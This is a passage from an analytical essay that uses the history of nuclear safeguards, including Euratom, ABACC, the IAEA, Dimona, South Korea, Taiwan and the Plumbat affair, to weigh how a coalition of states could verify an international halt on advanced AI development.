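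The negotiations have been slow. According to the IAEA's *Naval nuclear propulsion* (2024), Brazil asked in December 2021 to begin discussions and made a proposal in May 2022. The IAEA visited the relevant facilities and offered its own proposal in late 2022, with measures adapted to protect secrets while still assuring other countries that nobody was diverting the fuel. By November 2024 the three parties had met four more times and tested a way to inspect the prototype reactor, which Brazil is building on land, without exposing sensitive details. The agency expected consultations to continue "for the foreseeable future".

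In November 2025, *Statement by Minister SHIMIZU Chitaru at the IAEA Board of Governors Meeting* (Shimizu, 2025) acknowledged that the discussions had sped up and that inspectors were regularly visiting to check the design. The discussions had still not produced an arrangement, and none seems to have been announced by late 2026.

The negotiators may have plenty of time. Petrov (2026), in *Brazil Nuclear Submarine Delayed to 2038 as Funding Falls Short*, reports that the submarine is now thirteen years late and that the navy says it needs another $194 million a year. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva has promised to speed up the work, according to Bahia Notícias' *Lula defende enriquecimento de urânio para fins pacíficos e acelera submarino nuclear*. A halt coalition would not have this extra time, because its members' armed forces already use AI chips. It would have to agree on rules for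 military computing before the halt began.

ABACC has taken part throughout, and Brazil sent its early design information to the IAEA through it. But the IAEA is entitled to information from other countries that a two-country agency has no right to. After press reports in March 2024 that France would continue to help with the submarines, the IAEA asked the French government what it was supplying. France answered five months later that its cooperation concerned conventional components and dated from 2008. France's own agreements required it to report relevant nuclear cooperation to the IAEA, but not to ABACC. A halt coalition whose members bought chips or hired engineers from outsiders would have the same gap in its information as ABACC unless the outsiders agreed to answer its questions.

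Other governments are watching the terms of Brazil's arrangement. InDepthNews expects it and a similar one for Australia to set precedents for every later country that wants nuclear-powered submarines. South Korea has already asked to start its own talks (The Korea Times, *IAEA says Korea notifies intent to consult on safeguards arrangement*, 2026). *Agenda item 5(e): Naval Nuclear Propulsion*, a statement to the IAEA's board published by the Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission, Vienna, welcomed Brazil's cooperation and defended every member's right to confidential talks with the agency's staff, in which Australia has an obvious interest. Governments that want the same exemption make poor critics of one another, and several members of a halt coalition would probably want one for their armed forces.

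### A diplomatic quarrel in 2026

Relations between Argentina and Brazil became much worse in July 2026. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, spoke at the São Paulo convention that nominated Flávio Bolsonaro, an opponent of Lula, for the presidency. ABC News' *Brazil recalls ambassador after Argentina's President Milei insults government officials* (2026) reports that Brazil then recalled its ambassador from Buenos Aires. MercoPress' *Mercosur's two largest partners in their worst diplomatic crisis* (2026) calls this the sharpest diplomatic response between the two in years. In August, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Brazil Wants Argentine Ambassador Out, Says Buenos Aires* (2026), Brazil asked the Argentine ambassador to leave and downgraded its own mission.

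The inspectors kept working. In late October, ten new Argentine inspectors took ABACC's general course in Buenos Aires. ABACC reports that on 3 November officials from both countries' foreign ministries and nuclear regulators joined the IAEA in Rio de Janeiro for the annual meeting on the four-party agreement.

CEBRI, a Brazilian think tank, attributes ABACC's resilience to its insulation from the foreign ministries, the continuity of its technical experts, equal treatment in inspection and a shared interest in avoiding a nuclear arms race. Both ministries attended the November meeting, which suggests that the insulation is only partial. The experts are probably more important, because most of their jobs do not depend on how well the two presidents get along.

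This was also a fairly easy test, because the presidents were quarrelling about politics and manners, and neither had accused the other of cheating. Culshaw (2026), in *Argentina retira a su embajador de Brasil*, reported that trade had not suffered either. A quarrel over a suspected violation would involve the inspectors directly, and ABACC has never faced one in public.

### From two equals to a larger group

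ABACC's equal division between Argentina and Brazil suits them because their nuclear industries are roughly equal. Each has enrichment plants, reactors and trained people, so each can offer the other as much access as it asks for. If either withdrew, it would lose access to the other's plants. A halt coalition of the United States and nine countries with few advanced chips would lack this balance.

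The commission would be difficult to enlarge for the same reason. Argentina and Brazil are equals, so they never had to choose between equal and weighted votes. If each of ten members had two seats, nine countries with few data centres could outvote the United States, which has the most and would be unlikely to accept that. If votes were weighted by computing power, the United States could block any finding against itself.

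Staffing might be the hardest part to copy. If no one may inspect their own country, most inspectors have to come from the countries with the least to inspect. ABACC shows a mild version of this, since Argentines did most of the work in 2024 although Brazil had more inspectors on the list. ABACC manages because both countries have plenty of nuclear engineers. Suppose that 75 of a coalition's 100 large data centres were in the United States. The other members would have to supply inspectors for all 75, but most people with experience of running such sites would be Americans, whom the rule would bar from inspecting them. The coalition could let Americans join mixed teams at American sites, but they would then be judging their own country's compliance, and perhaps a former employer's.

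## Why outsiders would not accept allies' inspections as proof

Euratom and ABACC both have IAEA inspectors working beside their own. The members invited the IAEA in because countries outside each group would not take its word, not because the members doubted their own inspectors. A halt coalition could probably ignore outsiders' doubts at first, since it would need to convince only its own members. It would have to address those doubts once it asked China, or any other state that had stayed out, to halt as well.

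### Washington's exception for Euratom

In 1958 the United States and Euratom planned to build a million kilowatts of American-designed nuclear power capacity in Western Europe by 1963. When the United States supplied a reactor or its fuel to another country, it usually kept the right to send its own inspectors, but Euratom would not agree to this. In May the secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, told the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission that Euratom would break off the talks if Washington insisted. He explained in *Letter From Secretary of State Dulles to the Chairman* that the new community wanted equal status with the major powers, so it would not accept outside inspectors until those powers did too.

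The IAEA, founded the year before, was the obvious alternative, but its teams might include Soviet and East European staff. Max Kohnstamm, a Euratom official, said that IAEA inspection would bring neighbours "whom neither of us trust" into the heart of Europe (quoted in Ozga 2001, *The Principles of Nuclear Control*, a thesis based on American and British archives).

Sterling Cole, an American who was the IAEA's first director general, fought the arrangement, which critics called self-inspection. He complained that the United States was sorting countries into those it trusted, those it trusted more and those it did not trust at all. He warned that other regions would want the same privilege, and that somebody would soon propose a "Latinatom". American negotiators had a similar worry about Japan.

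They went ahead anyway. The State Department and the Atomic Energy Commission defended the decision in a progress report, which was sent to the National Security Council with *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*. They argued that the six countries' NATO ties to the United States justified special treatment, and that IAEA inspection was "politically infeasible at this time". Cole obtained two concessions. The IAEA could have first refusal on surplus plutonium from the reactors, and Euratom would consult it to keep the two inspection systems reasonably compatible.

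The United States may have given up less than Cole thought. In June 1960, the *Briefing Paper Prepared in the Department of State* admitted that American inspection rights had "very little validity in fact", because the United States was unable or unwilling to do the policing. The paper added that the United States could still check that Euratom's system worked.

That check turned out to be weak. According to Ozga, Euratom let American officials examine its methods, preferably at its headquarters, but would not show them its actual records or inspection reports. It also refused visits to compare the material in a plant with the accounts, saying they would infringe its sovereignty. By 1967 the Atomic Energy Commission had concluded that it could not judge how effective Euratom's safeguards were. Other governments had little chance of judging them when Euratom's most important supporter could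 not.

A British diplomat in Washington thought the arrangement acceptable because the six countries were "worthy of trust". But the ties to NATO that reassured the Americans alarmed the Soviets, and Ozga finds that Euratom's secrecy about its inspections made Soviet suspicion worse.

### The argument over Article III

When the Non-Proliferation Treaty was being negotiated, Article III was to settle who would check compliance. The first American draft, in August 1965, asked members to help apply safeguards by the IAEA "or equivalent international safeguards", which left room for Euratom. The Soviet Union wanted the article to name only the IAEA, and it was still insisting on this in April 1967, as Hughes (1967) reported in *Intelligence Note from Thomas L. Hughes to the Acting Secretary*.

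The Soviet Union objected to inspections by allies mainly because of West Germany. Goldschmidt, in *The Negotiation of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)*, writes that Soviet officials believed a regional inspectorate would let the Germans, to some extent, inspect themselves. The officials were willing to let the IAEA inspect their Warsaw Pact allies if it also inspected West Germany, but they would not open any plant in the Soviet Union.

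West Germany and Italy resisted most strongly. The American negotiator George Bunn recalls that they disliked the idea of Soviet nationals inspecting their plants and were not certain they wanted to give up nuclear weapons for ever (Bunn 2006, *Brief History of NPT Safeguards Article*). He describes Belgium and the Netherlands as more willing. West Germany and Japan also feared industrial espionage. To address these concerns, the United States and Britain offered in 1967 to let the IAEA inspect their civil plants, though each would decide which plants to exclude. Goldschmidt compares the two countries to travellers who may choose which suitcase the customs officer opens.

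The deputy director of the US disarmament agency suggested treating Euratom's inspectors like a company's bookkeepers and the IAEA's like outside accountants, who check the books from time to time. The Euratom countries could not agree on this, so the American draft of 1966 left out inspection. Roland Timerbaev, a Soviet negotiator, filled this gap by proposing that states accept IAEA safeguards "either individually or together with other states". This wording would let Euratom's members negotiate with the IAEA as a group without the treaty having to mention Euratom.

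Neither delegation in Geneva had permission to change its government's position. Bunn and Timerbaev worked out a text with their colleagues, and each delegation sent it home as the other's draft. The American ambassador Robert Schaetzel then had to persuade Euratom to accept it. In *Aide-Memoire to Commissioner Martino by Robert Schaetzel* (1967), he accepted the wording because he believed it would let Euratom's members bargain collectively. The United States and the Soviet Union presented the agreed article on 18 January 1968.

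Euratom had wanted the treaty to recognise its inspections as equal to the IAEA's. Instead it got the same standing as any country's national accounting system, which the IAEA would verify. But its members had some leverage, because the treaty would mean little without West Germany. They signed it and then withheld ratification until they had negotiated IAEA rules they would accept. West Germany and Italy did not ratify until the mid-1970s.

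### What the IAEA may check for itself

Euratom, the IAEA and seven states without nuclear weapons signed their agreement in Brussels in April 1973, fifteen years after Washington had made its exception. The IAEA published it as *The Text of the Agreement between Belgium, Denmark* (1973), usually known by its document number, INFCIRC/193. The central bargain is in Article 3. The IAEA must make "independent measurements and observations" to verify Euratom's findings, but it must take "due account" of how effective Euratom's own system is when deciding how much to do. Accountants similarly do less counting in a company with good internal controls, though they always do some.

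Under a protocol to the agreement, Euratom collects the plant operators' reports, keeps central accounts and sends the IAEA the changes every month. Before an inspection, it tells the IAEA which items Euratom's inspectors will examine, so that the IAEA can decide whether to attend. IAEA inspectors observe Euratom's inspectors wherever that is enough, and they may make unplanned checks of their own if these are essential and urgent. Both bodies normally take samples from the same randomly chosen batches. Afterwards, Euratom gives the IAEA its working papers for the inspections the IAEA attended and its reports on the others.

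The protocol also limits how much the IAEA inspects each plant, but the IAEA can inspect more if Euratom cuts back its own inspections there. This gives Euratom's members a selfish reason to keep their own inspectorate strong, and a halt coalition could easily copy the rule.

Several clauses address fears from the 1960s. Euratom and its members can object to individual inspectors, although the IAEA's board may step in if repeated refusals obstruct inspections. Inspectors can study especially sensitive designs on Euratom's premises without taking copies away. The IAEA may not pass what it learns to any government, except for specific information that its board needs.

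The members conceded more on how compliance is judged. Under Article 19, the IAEA's board can report a case to the UN Security Council if the agency "is not able to verify" that no material has been diverted, after giving the state a reasonable chance to reassure the board. The IAEA does not have to prove diversion, so the burden of proof lies largely with the inspected state. This could matter a great deal for AI, because inspectors would be far more likely to find that a cheater's records are missing than to find a forbidden model.

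### From watching inspectors to sharing the work

At first the IAEA took the idea of observation literally. At plants handling natural or low-enriched uranium, it sent as many inspectors as Euratom did and had them follow Euratom's inspectors around. At enrichment plants and plants with plutonium or highly enriched uranium, the two agencies worked in joint teams. *Safeguards in the European Union*, by the IAEA officials Thorstensen and Chitumbo, describes how wasteful this became. In 1990 the IAEA took more than 300 samples at plants in these countries and Euratom probably took at least as many, although about 300 between them would have been enough. Each agency was also developing its own video surveillance system.

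In April 1992 the IAEA's director general, Hans Blix, and the European commissioner responsible for Euratom signed the New Partnership Approach. Its main rule, "one job, one person", meant that a single inspector from either body would carry out each task. Quality checks would let the other body rely on the result. An ordinary power reactor, for example, would have one full stock check and three interim visits a year, each of which one inspector from either body could carry out. Euratom's staff could install and remove the cameras because the equipment recorded where it had been, and the two bodies would review the recordings together.

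| IAEA inspection effort, person-days a year | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First plutonium fuel plant | about 650 | 330 |
| Second plutonium fuel plant | about 410 | 290 |
| Uranium fuel plant in Germany | 450 | 65 |
| All the countries under the 1973 agreement | about 3,000 | about 1,200 |

Some of the fall occurred because two large plants had closed and the first plutonium fuel plant was not fully operating. Still, the German figure suggests that much of the earlier effort had added little.

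Blix told the IAEA's board in June 1992 that its members would accept a genuine partnership with Euratom but not the delegation of the agency's tasks to it. The IAEA had to see all the necessary information and reach its own conclusions. A suspicious outsider would probably accept nothing less, and a halt coalition that simply sent China an annual certificate would not meet that standard.

A second inspectorate can also make it harder to keep inspections a surprise. Mildenstein writes in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's bulletin that Euratom must take part in the IAEA's random short-notice inspections and may get only 24 to 48 hours' warning. Euratom keeps inspectors on stand-by, but telling a second office in advance increases the risk of a leak.

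The best recent argument for having both inspectorates is the case of a Portuguese research centre that received a warning in 2021. Mildenstein links the warning to IAEA inspectors, who had used the wider powers they gained in 2004 to find nuclear material that the centre had written off as used up, discarded or sent to waste. This was bad bookkeeping and apparently not diversion. The European Commission issued the warning, and the IAEA took no enforcement action of its own. The outside inspectorate therefore supplied the detection (d in the deterrence condition), and the joint inspectorate supplied the response (r).

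### Argentina and Brazil add the IAEA at once

Argentina and Brazil accepted outside inspection much faster than Western Europe had. Nuclear Engineering International's chronology shows that they began negotiating with the IAEA in November 1990, when they announced their common accounting system. They signed the four-party agreement thirteen months later, although Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not oblige them to, since neither had yet joined the treaty. They wanted foreign governments and suppliers to believe them, and by 1990 they could see from Euratom's experience that a regional inspectorate would not be enough to achieve this.

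Cole's "Latinatom" was eventually created, but with the IAEA involved. The *1991 Agreement Between the Republic of Argentina, the Federative Republic of Brazil* (1991), published by the Centre for International Law, has the same outline as Euratom's agreement, with 98 articles and a protocol. The IAEA and ABACC inspect jointly, as Jonas, Carlson and Goorevich (2012) note in *The NSG decision on sensitive nuclear transfers*. If either country broke the rules, the IAEA would refer the case to the Security Council, according to NTI, an American non-profit group.

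### What China might ask of a halt coalition

If the United States and its allies inspected one another's data centres for five years and then asked China to join the halt, China could repeat the Soviet objection. The countries vouching for one another would be military partners, and several of them cooperate to keep advanced chips from China. Their good relations might make the inspections more thorough, but China would have no way of knowing that. It would presumably demand to send its own inspectors or to rely on a body in which it had a say.

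A coalition would have to prepare for this demand from the start, because computing is harder to check afterwards than uranium. An IAEA inspector who first visited a German plant in the 1970s could still weigh and sample the material in its stores, whereas an inspector who first visited a data centre in the fifth year of a halt could count the chips but not see what they had done in the second year. The evidence would be in the operators' records, if anyone had kept them in a form that would reveal tampering. A coalition that guarded its records as closely as Euratom once did, or that deleted them, could never prove its early compliance.

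The coalition could also borrow Timerbaev's phrase "together with". If a later worldwide treaty let states accept inspection together with others, the members could keep their own inspectorate while outsiders checked its work.

The nuclear precedent is limited because AI has no body comparable to the IAEA. By 1965 the IAEA already had inspectors and rules, and Bunn points out that it ran the only nuclear inspection system that both superpowers had helped to create. The Soviet Union could therefore propose it in place of Euratom. Even so, the superpowers needed more than two years to agree on one article, and the IAEA and Euratom's members needed another five to sign the detailed rules. For AI, it is hard to imagine the United States accepting inspectors from the World AI Cooperation Organisation that China is promoting. A coalition and China would have to design the outside inspectorate while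 arguing over what it could see.

The Soviet position also reflected political concerns. Moscow feared a German bomb, and according to Goldschmidt it accepted the treaty's main terms only after Washington had dropped a plan for a shared NATO nuclear force. Its refusal to trust Euratom therefore does not show that Euratom's inspectors did poor work. China might likewise demand less inspection if it were offered a better political bargain, while under a worse one no amount might satisfy it.

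The main difficulty in applying the nuclear precedent to an AI halt is that the strongest powers exempted themselves from inspection or chose which of their plants to show. The Soviet Union cared most about West Germany, which had no nuclear weapons and depended on the United States for its defence. In an AI halt, China would care most about the United States, and the nuclear settlement offers no example of the United States opening everything a rival wanted to see. American negotiators would also ask for the same access in China. Euratom insisted on similar reciprocity in 1958, when it refused outside inspectors until the major powers admitted them too, and its members held out for another fifteen years.

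## Cases in which allies deceived or caught allies

A Chinese negotiator who distrusted a coalition's inspections of its own members could cite Israel. American scientists toured the Israeli reactor at Dimona eight or nine times in the 1960s and never found the plant where Israel separated plutonium for bombs. American officials could reply that the United States caught South Korea and Taiwan doing similar work in the 1970s and 1980s and made both stop.

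### Guests at Dimona

France and Israel secretly agreed in 1957 to build a nuclear complex near Dimona, in the Negev desert. A reactor like Dimona's produces plutonium inside its uranium fuel. To use the plutonium in a bomb, it must be extracted from the used fuel by a chemical process called reprocessing. France designed a six-storey underground plant to do this. Cohen and Burr (2025), in *How Israel Deceived the U.S. and Built the Bomb*, call the plant a secret within a secret, because very few of the people who knew about the reactor had heard of the plant.

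American intelligence discovered Israel's reactor at Dimona in late 1960, and Israel's prime minister, David Ben-Gurion, said it was for research. American scientists visited in 1961 and 1962, but *Kennedy, Dimona and the Nuclear Proliferation Problem* (Cohen and Burr) describes their tours as stage-managed. In April 1963 the United States asked for two visits a year with full access, and Ben-Gurion offered one a year like those before (Brubeck 1963, in *JFK & Israel's Nuclear Program*). Letters published by the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, show that President John F. Kennedy then warned that American support for Israel could be "seriously jeopardized". Ben-Gurion's successor, Levi Eshkol, agreed that summer to "periodic visits".

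The United States and Israel never wrote down what the American visitors could do. In late 1964 the State Department tried to secure at least two days on site, access to all facilities and operating records, independent measurements, and the right to check where any plutonium had gone. Eshkol refused, saying such terms would infringe Israel's sovereignty, and Washington did not insist. The Americans had to come as "invited guests of Israel and not 'inspectors'", according to Cohen and Burr (2021), in *How Israel Built a Nuclear Program Right Under the Americans’ Noses*.

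Three American experts spent ten hours at Dimona on 30 January 1965. Their Israeli hosts ended the visit before the experts had been inside every building, and treated questions about uranium bought abroad as outside the visit's scope. The experts still reported that they had seen enough to judge the site, and that it had "no near-term possibility" of a weapons programme. Israel finished the underground plant that year and began producing plutonium for weapons in 1966.

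Dimona's staff spent weeks preparing for each visit. Israeli sources told the journalist Seymour Hersh that the preparations included a fake control room, with instruments that misrepresented how the reactor was running. In 1964 the staff showed the visitors the space where a small reprocessing plant would have gone, and said they had postponed the plant indefinitely. The director said in 1965 that the used fuel would probably go back to France, but Israel later reprocessed it at Dimona every six months.

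The Americans also misled themselves. Their analysts assumed that Israel had no reprocessing plant and would need about two years to build one after deciding to do so, so yearly visits seemed frequent enough. But a secret intelligence report of December 1960 had already listed a "plutonium separation plant" as part of the project. Cohen and Burr cannot explain why later estimates left it out.

The State Department's intelligence bureau gave a second warning in March 1967. It reported that, according to sources in Tel Aviv, Israel had finished or nearly finished a separation plant at Dimona and could assemble a bomb within eight weeks. An American team visited Dimona in late April, though it is not known whether anyone had told them about the report. They wrote that Dimona had no reprocessing plant "in existence or under construction". About a month later, during the crisis before the Six-Day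 War, Israel assembled its first two or three nuclear devices.

Later teams mostly repeated the earlier mistake because the Israelis controlled what every team saw, and every team began with the same wrong assumption. If each visit had had an independent 30 per cent chance of finding the plant, eight visits would have had a 94 per cent chance of finding it. A halt coalition could reduce the risk of repeated mistakes by changing its inspectors and letting them choose, on the day, which rooms to enter.

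### How the visits ended

President Richard Nixon met Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir, in September 1969. Neither government has published a record of what the two leaders agreed. Historians generally believe that Israel agreed not to test a nuclear weapon or announce that it had one, and that the United States stopped pressing Israel to give up its weapons. The visits ended that year. According to Cohen and Burr, no American president since has acknowledged the deal or Israel's nuclear weapons.

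The United States stopped its visits at about the time it was learning that Israel was building nuclear weapons. Henry Kissinger, later Nixon's national security adviser, had told American diplomats in Tel Aviv as early as 1965 that he believed this was happening. In terms of the deterrence condition, d was low throughout the visits, and r proved close to zero when better information arrived.

Cohen and Burr think President Lyndon Johnson's administration had considerable leverage over Israel but chose not to use it, because it weighed the spread of nuclear weapons against its other interests in the region. They also think the terms proposed in 1964, which resemble later IAEA practice, could have helped expose suspicious activity. But they call the failure "practically unavoidable", given how little Washington knew about the French contract and how far Israel would go to protect the project.

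### South Korea's French contract

In the early 1970s Saint-Gobain, the French company that had supplied the hidden plant at Dimona, agreed to sell South Korea a small reprocessing plant. Documents collected in Burr (2017), *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I*, show that this time a French diplomat confirmed the negotiations to the head of the US disarmament agency.

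The United States already suspected South Korea's military ruler, Park Chung-hee, of seeking nuclear weapons. In November 1974, Kissinger received a report that Park had told Korean journalists he had ordered scientists to build atomic bombs by 1977. Park wanted the bombs because he feared the Americans would leave. They had decided in 1970 to withdraw 20,000 of their 63,000 troops from South Korea, and South Vietnam's collapse in 1975 made their promises look even weaker.

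American officials began with the suppliers. France said it would not object if South Korea cancelled, provided Saint-Gobain recovered its costs. Canada was selling South Korea a power reactor and used the sale to press Park into ratifying the Non-Proliferation Treaty in April 1975. The United States also got South Korea to agree to an American veto over reprocessing fuel from American-built reactors.

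Then Washington put pressure on South Korea itself. *Memorandum From Jan Lodal and David Elliott*, sent to Kissinger, describes a plan to warn the South Koreans that they might lose an American loan for their second nuclear power station. Kissinger hesitated, and his officials wondered whether he thought this put too much pressure on an ally that already felt insecure. He approved the approach after the French and Canadians had accepted it and Congress had made the loan depend on cancellation.

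South Korea refused in September 1975 and again in October. Its officials said that the plant was for study and asked why Japan could have a much larger one. A senior science official offered to open the plant to American inspectors as well as the IAEA's. Myron Kratzer of the State Department replied that the quality of inspection was not the problem. The United States did not want a plutonium plant in South Korea at all. Inspectors could have confirmed that the plant was separating plutonium only for research, but they could not have stopped Park from expelling them and keeping the plutonium. The United States estimated that the plant could have produced 20 kilograms a year, enough for about three bombs.

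Inspection of an AI halt would have the same limit. A member could follow every rule while amassing chips for permitted work, then leave the coalition and start a forbidden training run the next day. To prevent this, the coalition would have to limit how many chips members own as well as how they use them.

American officials did not believe South Korea's denials. They detected "an element of bluff" in its position and wanted to keep up the pressure, according to a memorandum released by the National Security Archive. According to a CIA report described in Nautilus Institute's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb*, Park ended the talks with France in January 1976 and suspended the whole weapons programme that December, although some of the work continued. White House staff had warned in 1975 that South Korea would still have reasons to want a bomb even if the United States stopped the plant.

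### Taiwan's promises

Taiwan let in American inspectors over several years and still tried to cheat. It had bought from Canada the same model of research reactor that produced the plutonium for India's first nuclear test. In 1972, American analysts thought the reactor could make enough plutonium for two bombs a year. The Institute for Nuclear Energy Research, which ran the reactor, kept looking for ways to reprocess the fuel. Burr (2007), in *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s*, documents confrontations between the United States and Taiwan in three successive years.

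In September 1976 Taiwan's premier, Chiang Ching-kuo, promised the American ambassador that all work on reprocessing would stop. A few months later the Americans learned that the institute was in touch with a Dutch firm about reprocessing technology, and in January 1977 they sent a team of nuclear experts. Separately, an inspector, probably from the IAEA, found that the pond holding the reactor's used fuel had an exit that the safeguards did not cover. Although nobody could show that any fuel had left through it, the Americans demanded that Taiwan suspend the reactor's operation, hand over its plutonium and drop all research that could lead to a weapon.

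Taiwan complied by closing the laboratory where it could have separated small amounts of plutonium and shutting down the reactor. It told all but a few of the institute's officials that the reactor shutdown was for routine maintenance. In 1978 another American team found signs of secret uranium enrichment at a second institute, which had links to the armed forces and whose director had not wanted the team to come. Chiang, by then president, complained that the United States was treating Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate", but then gave a firmer promise.

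He also offered twice to let American scientists work permanently alongside Taiwanese ones, the first time at Taiwan's expense. In 1976 the ambassador was unenthusiastic, partly because the arrangement might imply that Washington was dissatisfied with the IAEA's inspectors, and he proposed periodic visits instead. By 1978 the ambassador thought the idea useful. Resident inspectors would also suit a halt coalition, which would need continuous monitoring.

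In January 1979, after the United States moved its diplomatic recognition to Beijing, a senior Taiwanese official argued at a defence symposium that "we need not keep the promise strictly and suffer". But the American team that came that May met cooperative staff and apparently saw nothing suspicious. In the late 1980s Taiwan secretly started building another plant to separate plutonium, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Bomb Program Revealed*.

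Cheung's *How a CIA informant stopped Taiwan from developing nuclear weapons* recounts that Colonel Chang Hsien-yi, the institute's deputy director and a CIA informant, exposed Taiwan's nuclear weapons program and defected to the United States in January 1988. American officials then visited the institute and found a hot cell, a shielded room for handling highly radioactive material. Taiwan had not yet separated any plutonium. Under American pressure, it dismantled the cell and shut the reactor. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988) briefly reported the news on 24 March.

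The United States was stricter with Taiwan than with Israel partly because it had more to lose from a Taiwanese bomb. It had guaranteed Taiwan's defence and was trying to improve relations with China, which might have reacted violently. Members of a halt coalition might likewise act sooner on a violation that endangered them than on one that only broke a rule.

### Two hundred tonnes lost at sea

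On 17 November 1968 a freighter called the *Scheersberg A* left Antwerp carrying about 200 tonnes of uranium concentrate in 560 drums. The drums were labelled "plumbat", which suggests lead, and were supposed to go to Genoa. The ship reached a Turkish port two weeks later with an empty hold. TIME's *Uranium* reported in 1977 that Israel's intelligence service secretly owned the ship, and that the crew had moved the cargo to an Israeli vessel at night near Cyprus. Israel has denied responsibility.

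The deal should have looked strange, because the buyer, Asmara Chemie, was a small West German chemical company that had never bought uranium before, and it was paying $3.7 million. It said that a paint company in Milan would process the uranium, but that company had never handled any either. The cargo did not need an export permit because it was nominally moving from one Euratom member to another. Euratom's supply division, rather than its inspectors, was responsible for approving the contract. An official there confirmed that industry could use uranium as a catalyst, which was the buyer's stated purpose, but nobody investigated the buyer.

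About two months after the ship sailed, Euratom sent the paint company a routine question and learned that the uranium had not arrived. Euratom took several more months to confirm that the cargo was missing. Asmara Chemie then refused to name its client, calling this a commercial secret. Euratom could inspect nuclear plants and punish companies, but it had no police, so it asked national authorities for help. TIME says that the West German investigation stopped abruptly soon after it began, while other accounts say that only the German police made a serious effort. At the end of 1969 the European Commission closed the file and kept the loss secret.

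It stayed secret until 1977, when a former lawyer for a US Senate committee revealed it at a conference in Salzburg. *Statement by Dr. Guido Brunner, Member of the Commission* (Brunner, 1977) records that Brunner had to answer questions from the European Parliament that May. One European official later admitted that publicity would have made the security rules look ridiculous.

The loss was less dangerous than it sounds, because uranium concentrate must be enriched, or put through a reactor and a reprocessing plant, before it can be used in a bomb. American officials took the news calmly, but Israel had both the reactor and the plant.

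If TIME's sources are right, at least one member government was deceiving the rest. They said that West Germany had agreed to let Israel disguise the purchase as a private deal, in return for access to Israeli enrichment technology. The West German government would neither confirm nor deny this. A joint inspectorate that relies on national police would struggle to investigate such a deception if the police answer to a government that took part in it.

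A halt coalition could learn from both failures, because smuggled chips would probably also move through small companies with plausible paperwork. Officials would need to check whether each buyer had any use for the chips and confirm every delivery within days. An inspectorate that has been fooled has an interest in keeping quiet about it, which strengthens the case for sending its findings directly to every member.

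### An agency that never reached French bombs

Western European allies first tried to inspect one another's weapons through the Agency for the Control of Armaments. It belonged to the Western European Union, a defence group of Britain, France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. The seven countries created the Agency under agreements signed in Paris in October 1954, which also allowed West Germany to rearm. West Germany promised not to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons on its territory, and the Agency was to check that it kept the promise. The Agency was also to check that members' stocks of other weapons on the European mainland stayed within agreed levels, so it had no authority to inspect Britain's home territory.

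France had made no promise about nuclear weapons. Under the agreements, once a mainland member had moved from experiments to "effective production" of nuclear weapons, the Western European Union's council would decide by majority vote how many that member could hold, and the Agency would check the number. France tested a bomb in 1960 and had nuclear bombers in service by the middle of the decade. The council never set a number, so the Agency had nothing to check and never inspected a French nuclear weapon.

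The other members could in principle have outvoted France, but they probably saw no point, because France would not have given up its bomb for them and they needed its cooperation on much else. France's attitude was well known, and Ozga found that in the Euratom negotiations it favoured safeguards for other countries but not for itself. The Dutch objected to a separate French military programme, but the ministers eventually gave way because they wanted France to take part. France's socialist prime minister, Guy Mollet, had announced in January 1956 that the country would forgo nuclear weapons, but the promise did not last.

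The Agency did inspect conventional weapons, within limits. A convention signed in 1957 would have given inspectors a firm legal right to enter private factories, but not every member ratified it, and the Agency had to arrange such visits in advance. It continued its other work for decades, but its annual count of inspections did not reflect that the most powerful weapons on the western European mainland were outside the system.

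A halt coalition could make the same mistake if it put off setting a ceiling on military computing, because the country with the most military computers would have a strong incentive to keep delaying the decision. The members could instead write the ceiling into the treaty and require a vote to raise it.

### Access, dependence and the will to act

| Case | Access | Dependence on the inspecting side | Response |
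|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, 1961–69 | Guided tours, usually of a day | Substantial, but France had built the reactor | Washington ended the visits |
| South Korea, 1974–76 | None to the planned plant | Very high: troops, loans and fuel | Pressure until it cancelled |
| Taiwan, 1976–88 | Repeated visits by experts | Very high: defence and fuel | Reactor shut in 1977 and 1988 |
| Plumbat, 1968–69 | Paperwork | Low: the buyer could withhold its client's name | A failed inquiry, then secrecy |
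| France, from 1960 | None to nuclear weapons | Low | None |

Better access did not reliably improve detection. The Americans learned of South Korea's plans from French diplomats and other sources, without inspecting anything. In Taiwan they inspected repeatedly, but a spy exposed the last attempt. In Israel they had more access than in South Korea but learned less, because the French kept quiet about what they had sold. If the French had been as open about Dimona as they later were about South Korea, the first American team in 1961 would have known what to look for. A halt coalition might therefore gain more from requiring chip suppliers to report their sales than from adding another inspection each year.

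Repeated inspections of Taiwan did help in another way, by giving the Americans grounds for specific demands in 1977, such as closing a particular laboratory. The tours of Dimona, however, did harm because their clean reports helped the State Department accept a longer gap before the next tour.

Dependence fits the outcomes better. South Korea and Taiwan relied on the United States for their defence and for nuclear fuel, and both yielded to American pressure. But Kennedy's threat shows that Israel was vulnerable to that pressure too, and his successors mostly chose not to apply it. Burr points out that Taiwan's authoritarian rulers could change nuclear policy without worrying about public opinion, but Eshkol used an upcoming election as a reason to delay a visit. Members of a coalition of democracies might be more like Israel in this respect.

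Depending on an ally for protection can also tempt a country to cheat. South Korea's Park Chung-hee wanted a bomb because he relied on American troops who might leave, and American analysts thought in 1972 that Taiwan had similar doubts about American protection. A coalition that threatened to withdraw military protection from a violator might stop one secret programme but give another member a reason to start its own. South Korea's case suggests that the coalition could make smaller threats instead, such as cancelling a loan.

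The United States inspected Israel and Taiwan, but none of these cases shows a weaker ally inspecting the United States. In a halt coalition, the United States would be in much the same position as France in the 1960s, and a member that imports all its chips would be in a position like South Korea's.

### Deceptions nobody has found

These five cases can't show how often allies deceive each other, because any case in which an ally fooled its inspectors and nobody talked is missing from the record. Historians know about Taiwan and South Korea because both governments were caught, and about Dimona and the missing uranium because somebody later talked.

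The resulting error could be large. Suppose ten allies had run secret programmes, inspectors caught five of them, and one of the other five later leaked. Historians would know of five failed deceptions and one successful one, and might conclude that allies catch five cheats in six when the true figure was one in two.

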